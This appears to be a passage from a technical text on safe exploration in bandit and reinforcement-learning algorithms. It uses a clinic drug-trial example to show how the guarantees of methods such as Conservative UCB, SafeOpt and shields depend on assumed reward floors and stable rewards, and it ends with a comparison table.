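The figure of 2,009 rounds depends on the assumption that no result is worse than −100. Suppose the clinic wrongly believes that the worst possible result is −1. It takes the default action for 29 rounds, tries the harmful drug in round 30 and ends up 99 below the floor. It then needs 1,980 default rounds to return to the floor. If the clinic could not assume any lower limit, it could never justify a first trial.

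Small steps depend on the same assumption but lose less when it is wrong. With an assumed worst case of −1, the clinic would give a share of 1/30, and the first patient to receive the harmful drug would lose 3.35 instead of the permitted 0.05. This is far less than 100.5, and an effect of this size would soon stand out from the noise. A doubtful lower limit is therefore a good reason to take small steps even when the budget would cover a large one.

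The methods also assume that rewards are stable. Suppose the clinic has given the good drug 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and its mean then falls to 0.2 because the disease has become resistant. If we ignore the width of the limits, the overall average stays above 0.45 for another 6,000 patients, and an agent that certifies each action from this average would break the per-round constraint with every one of them.

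The running total does better. The drug added 0.15 to the budget in each of the first 10,000 rounds, or 1,500 altogether, and it now takes away 0.25 per round, so the 1,500 lasts for 6,000 rounds. The average crosses 0.45 at the same point because it uses the same rewards as the total. The zero-reward test doesn't need stable alternatives, because it never estimates their means.

A change in the default is harder to handle. If the standard treatment's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the floor still rises by 0.45 each round, each default round lowers the budget by 0.05, and the agent has no safe action left. It would have to keep measuring the default and adjust the floor. Per-round methods have the same weakness, since they also take their first safe action from past experience.

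The table compares the guarantees under each method's own assumptions.

| Method | What it protects | When | With what certainty | What must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Total of the mean rewards | After every round | Probability 1−δ for the whole run | A default with a stable, non-negative mean; the lowest possible mean; the size of the noise |
| Zero-reward test | Total reward received | After every round | Certain | The default's constant reward; the lowest possible reward |
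| Small steps (SEGE and related methods) | Mean result of each action | Every round | High probability | A safe starting point; linear rewards; actions that can be mixed |
| Lottery between separate actions | Mean cost, averaged over the draw | Every round | High probability | A safe action and its distance from the limit |
| Limit on realised cost | Cost that actually occurs | Every round | 1−δ for each round, if the cost estimates hold | How the dose scales costs and noise |
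| SafeOpt | Mean result of each action | Every round | Probability 1−δ for the whole run | A safe starting set; how quickly results can change; a bound on the norm |
| Constrained Markov decision process with hard limits | Expected cost of each episode | Every episode | High probability | A policy with some margin below the limit |
| Bandits with knapsacks | Total cost | Whole run | Certain | An action without cost; the largest cost per round |
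| Fixed safety allowance | Total shortfall below μ0 | Until the experiment ends | Certain | μ0; the lowest possible reward |
| Shield | Whatever its list or model covers | Before every action | That of the list or model | Which actions are harmful |
| Supervisor | Whoever would receive a rejected action | Before an unfamiliar action | That of the supervisor's judgement | Someone who can judge untested actions |
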